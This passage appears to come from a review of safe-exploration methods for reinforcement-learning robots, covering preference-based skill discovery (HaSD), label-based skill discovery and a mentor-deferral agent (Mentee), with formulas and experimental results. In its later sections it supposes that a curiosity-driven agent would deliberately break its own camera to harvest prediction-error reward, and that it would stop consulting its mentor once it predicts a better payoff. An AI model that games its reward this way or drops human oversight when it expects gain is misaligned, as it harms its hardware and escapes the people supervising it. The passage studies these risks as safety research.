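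A hand-written rule can still be better when the danger is easy to define. In a test where the left half of the environment was hazardous, a version of METRA that assigned a value of 1 to the right half and 0 to the left did very well. But the hand-written reward for running without flipping failed on the Cheetah, apparently because ordinary running sometimes triggered the penalty for flipping.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their videos come from the same environments the robots train in, and that such videos are not readily available for real applications. To cover camera damage, someone would have to think of the damaging behaviour and film it.

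### Comparing and labelling behaviour during training

People can also respond to what a robot actually does, including things they had not expected. In Human-Aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD), by Hussonnois and colleagues, a person sees two pieces of behaviour and chooses the better one. A network learns a reward that explains these choices, using the formula

P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

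where R₁ and R₂ are the total learned rewards of the two pieces. If R₁ exceeds R₂ by 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the first. The robot's reward is then

r = α × r_human + r_diversity

with α setting how much the preferences count.

In the circular room with hazardous areas, HaSD nearly halved the hazard cost of a later task and barely reduced the share of goals reached. Another method that learned from preferences, but put them ahead of diversity, had an even lower hazard cost of 3.9, compared with HaSD's 6.7. However, its skills covered less of the room, so the robot reached only 68.9% of its goals. A larger α in HaSD similarly makes skills safer but less varied. Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a version that learns skills for a range of α values, so a user can choose the balance afterwards without giving more feedback.

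With only 40 comparisons, HaSD followed the preferences no better than LSD, which uses no feedback. In most experiments, a program made the choices, preferring paths that went far and avoided the hazards. To test human judgement, the researchers themselves made 1,400 comparisons in an hour and trained a model of their choices, which then stood in for them during training. The resulting skills were similar but somewhat less consistent in quality. The test gives little evidence of how well ordinary users would spot unfamiliar damage.

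Comparisons become less efficient when the robot should learn many kinds of behaviour. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead ask people to label each piece of behaviour, for example as "running", "jumping" or "irrelevant". They prove that, under their assumptions, the chance that a comparison is informative about a relevant behaviour shrinks in proportion to the number of categories, while the chance that a label is informative does not. In a test where the robot had to learn to reach between 2 and 16 sectors of a room, HaSD's coverage worsened markedly from four sectors onwards, while the new method covered the sectors more evenly.

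The main experiments used 1,400 simulated labels. In a test with four sectors, the researchers gave 400 labels by hand in about 20 minutes. Their labels differed from the simulated ones 30% of the time, but the robot learned similar skills. Hussonnois and colleagues measure whether skills are relevant and useful for later tasks, but do not report how often the skills are unsafe. They count backflips among the relevant skills for the Cheetah, although Kim and colleagues treat flipping as unsafe.

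Both methods start with a period in which the robot explores without human feedback, so it could break its camera before anyone has judged its behaviour. The labelling method also selects clips that are likely to show a relevant behaviour, which saves effort because only 2% of randomly chosen clips were relevant in one test. But with this selection, the person who gives the labels may never see a rare and unfamiliar action that scratches the lens.

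### A mentor who explores for the agent

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee to avoid the outcome that their theorem predicts for agents that explore thoroughly. It leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or an existing program. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs. When it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor, it is more likely to let the mentor choose the next action.

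It calculates this probability by considering periods of every length m. For each length, it estimates the information V it would gain, about the environment and about the mentor's habits, by following the mentor for m steps. The probability of deferring is

β = Σₘ Σₖ [1/(m²(m + 1))] × min(1, ηV/m)

where η sets how readily Mentee defers. The sum over k, from 0 to m − 1, also includes estimates from recent steps, which makes it more likely that the mentor stays in charge for the whole period. With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 1 bit from a single step contributes 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percentage points.

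Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, each with probability 1:

- The probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero over time.
- In the long run, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

The first result follows because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, and it would gain infinite information if it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability. The second follows because Mentee eventually predicts accurately how much its own policy and the mentor's would earn, and it chooses the better one. The proofs assume that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee does not become more and more farsighted.

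In the 10-by-10 maze with traps, the mentor knew where every trap was and avoided them all, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. At that rate, a robot that acts 20 times a second would need more than one decision a second from its mentor. A person could not decide that often, so the mentor would have to be a program, or the robot would have to defer in longer stretches.

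Mentee needs a mentor that is both safe and available. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest choosing a mentor to suit the danger, such as a pilot for flying. They also state that Mentee's exploration is safe but the agent as a whole is not, because it may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

That limitation is serious for a curious agent. Mentee was designed for an extrinsic reward, but suppose a designer rewarded it for prediction error instead. If it became confident that a broken camera produces static, breaking the camera would have the highest expected reward. Mentee would then have little to learn by deferring and would probably break the camera itself.

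### Damage that nobody anticipated

If the designer has foreseen camera damage, the formulas suggest that a limit or a multiplied reward discourages it more reliably than an added reward. If training succeeds in enforcing a limit, no amount of novelty makes up for violating it. DoDont multiplies the reward by a score, so a score near zero removes almost all the reward. HaSD adds a reward for human preferences, which a large enough reward for static could outweigh.

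Unforeseen damage is harder to prevent. Suppose a walking robot learns to steady itself by leaning its head against a brick wall, which slowly scratches its camera lens. A designer who had thought only about falls would not have anticipated this.

A cost limit on posture does not stop the robot from leaning on the wall, because the robot is upright. Estimating risk may make matters worse. Each time the robot leans on the wall, it measures a low risk of falling, which strengthens its estimate that the place is safe, so the recovery controller never takes over. DoDont has no video of the behaviour, and its network might well score it as wanted because the robot resembles the upright robots in the good videos.

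People who compare or label behaviour have a better chance, since they can object to something the designer never listed, but they would have to see the contact and suspect that it harms the lens. Hussonnois and colleagues, in both of their studies, showed the judges a still picture of the robot's path to make feedback quick, and such a picture would not reveal a scratch. If the judges also saw the camera's images, they could notice the marks and discourage further leaning, but the lens would already have some damage.

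A mentor might protect the lens without knowing it was at risk. An operator who drives the robot around the room probably never leans it against a wall, because there is no reason to. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point when they compare a mentor with a supervisor who vetoes dangerous actions. They prefer the supervisor if people can recognise danger as it arises. In complex environments, however, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions just because it is complicated and unfamiliar.

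This is the best argument for using a mentor to guard against unforeseen sensor damage, but the experiment does not test it because the mentor in the maze knew every trap. The mentor's protection also ends when the robot stops deferring to the mentor. If the robot comes to predict that leaning on the wall will earn more reward, it can lean on the wall without consulting anyone.
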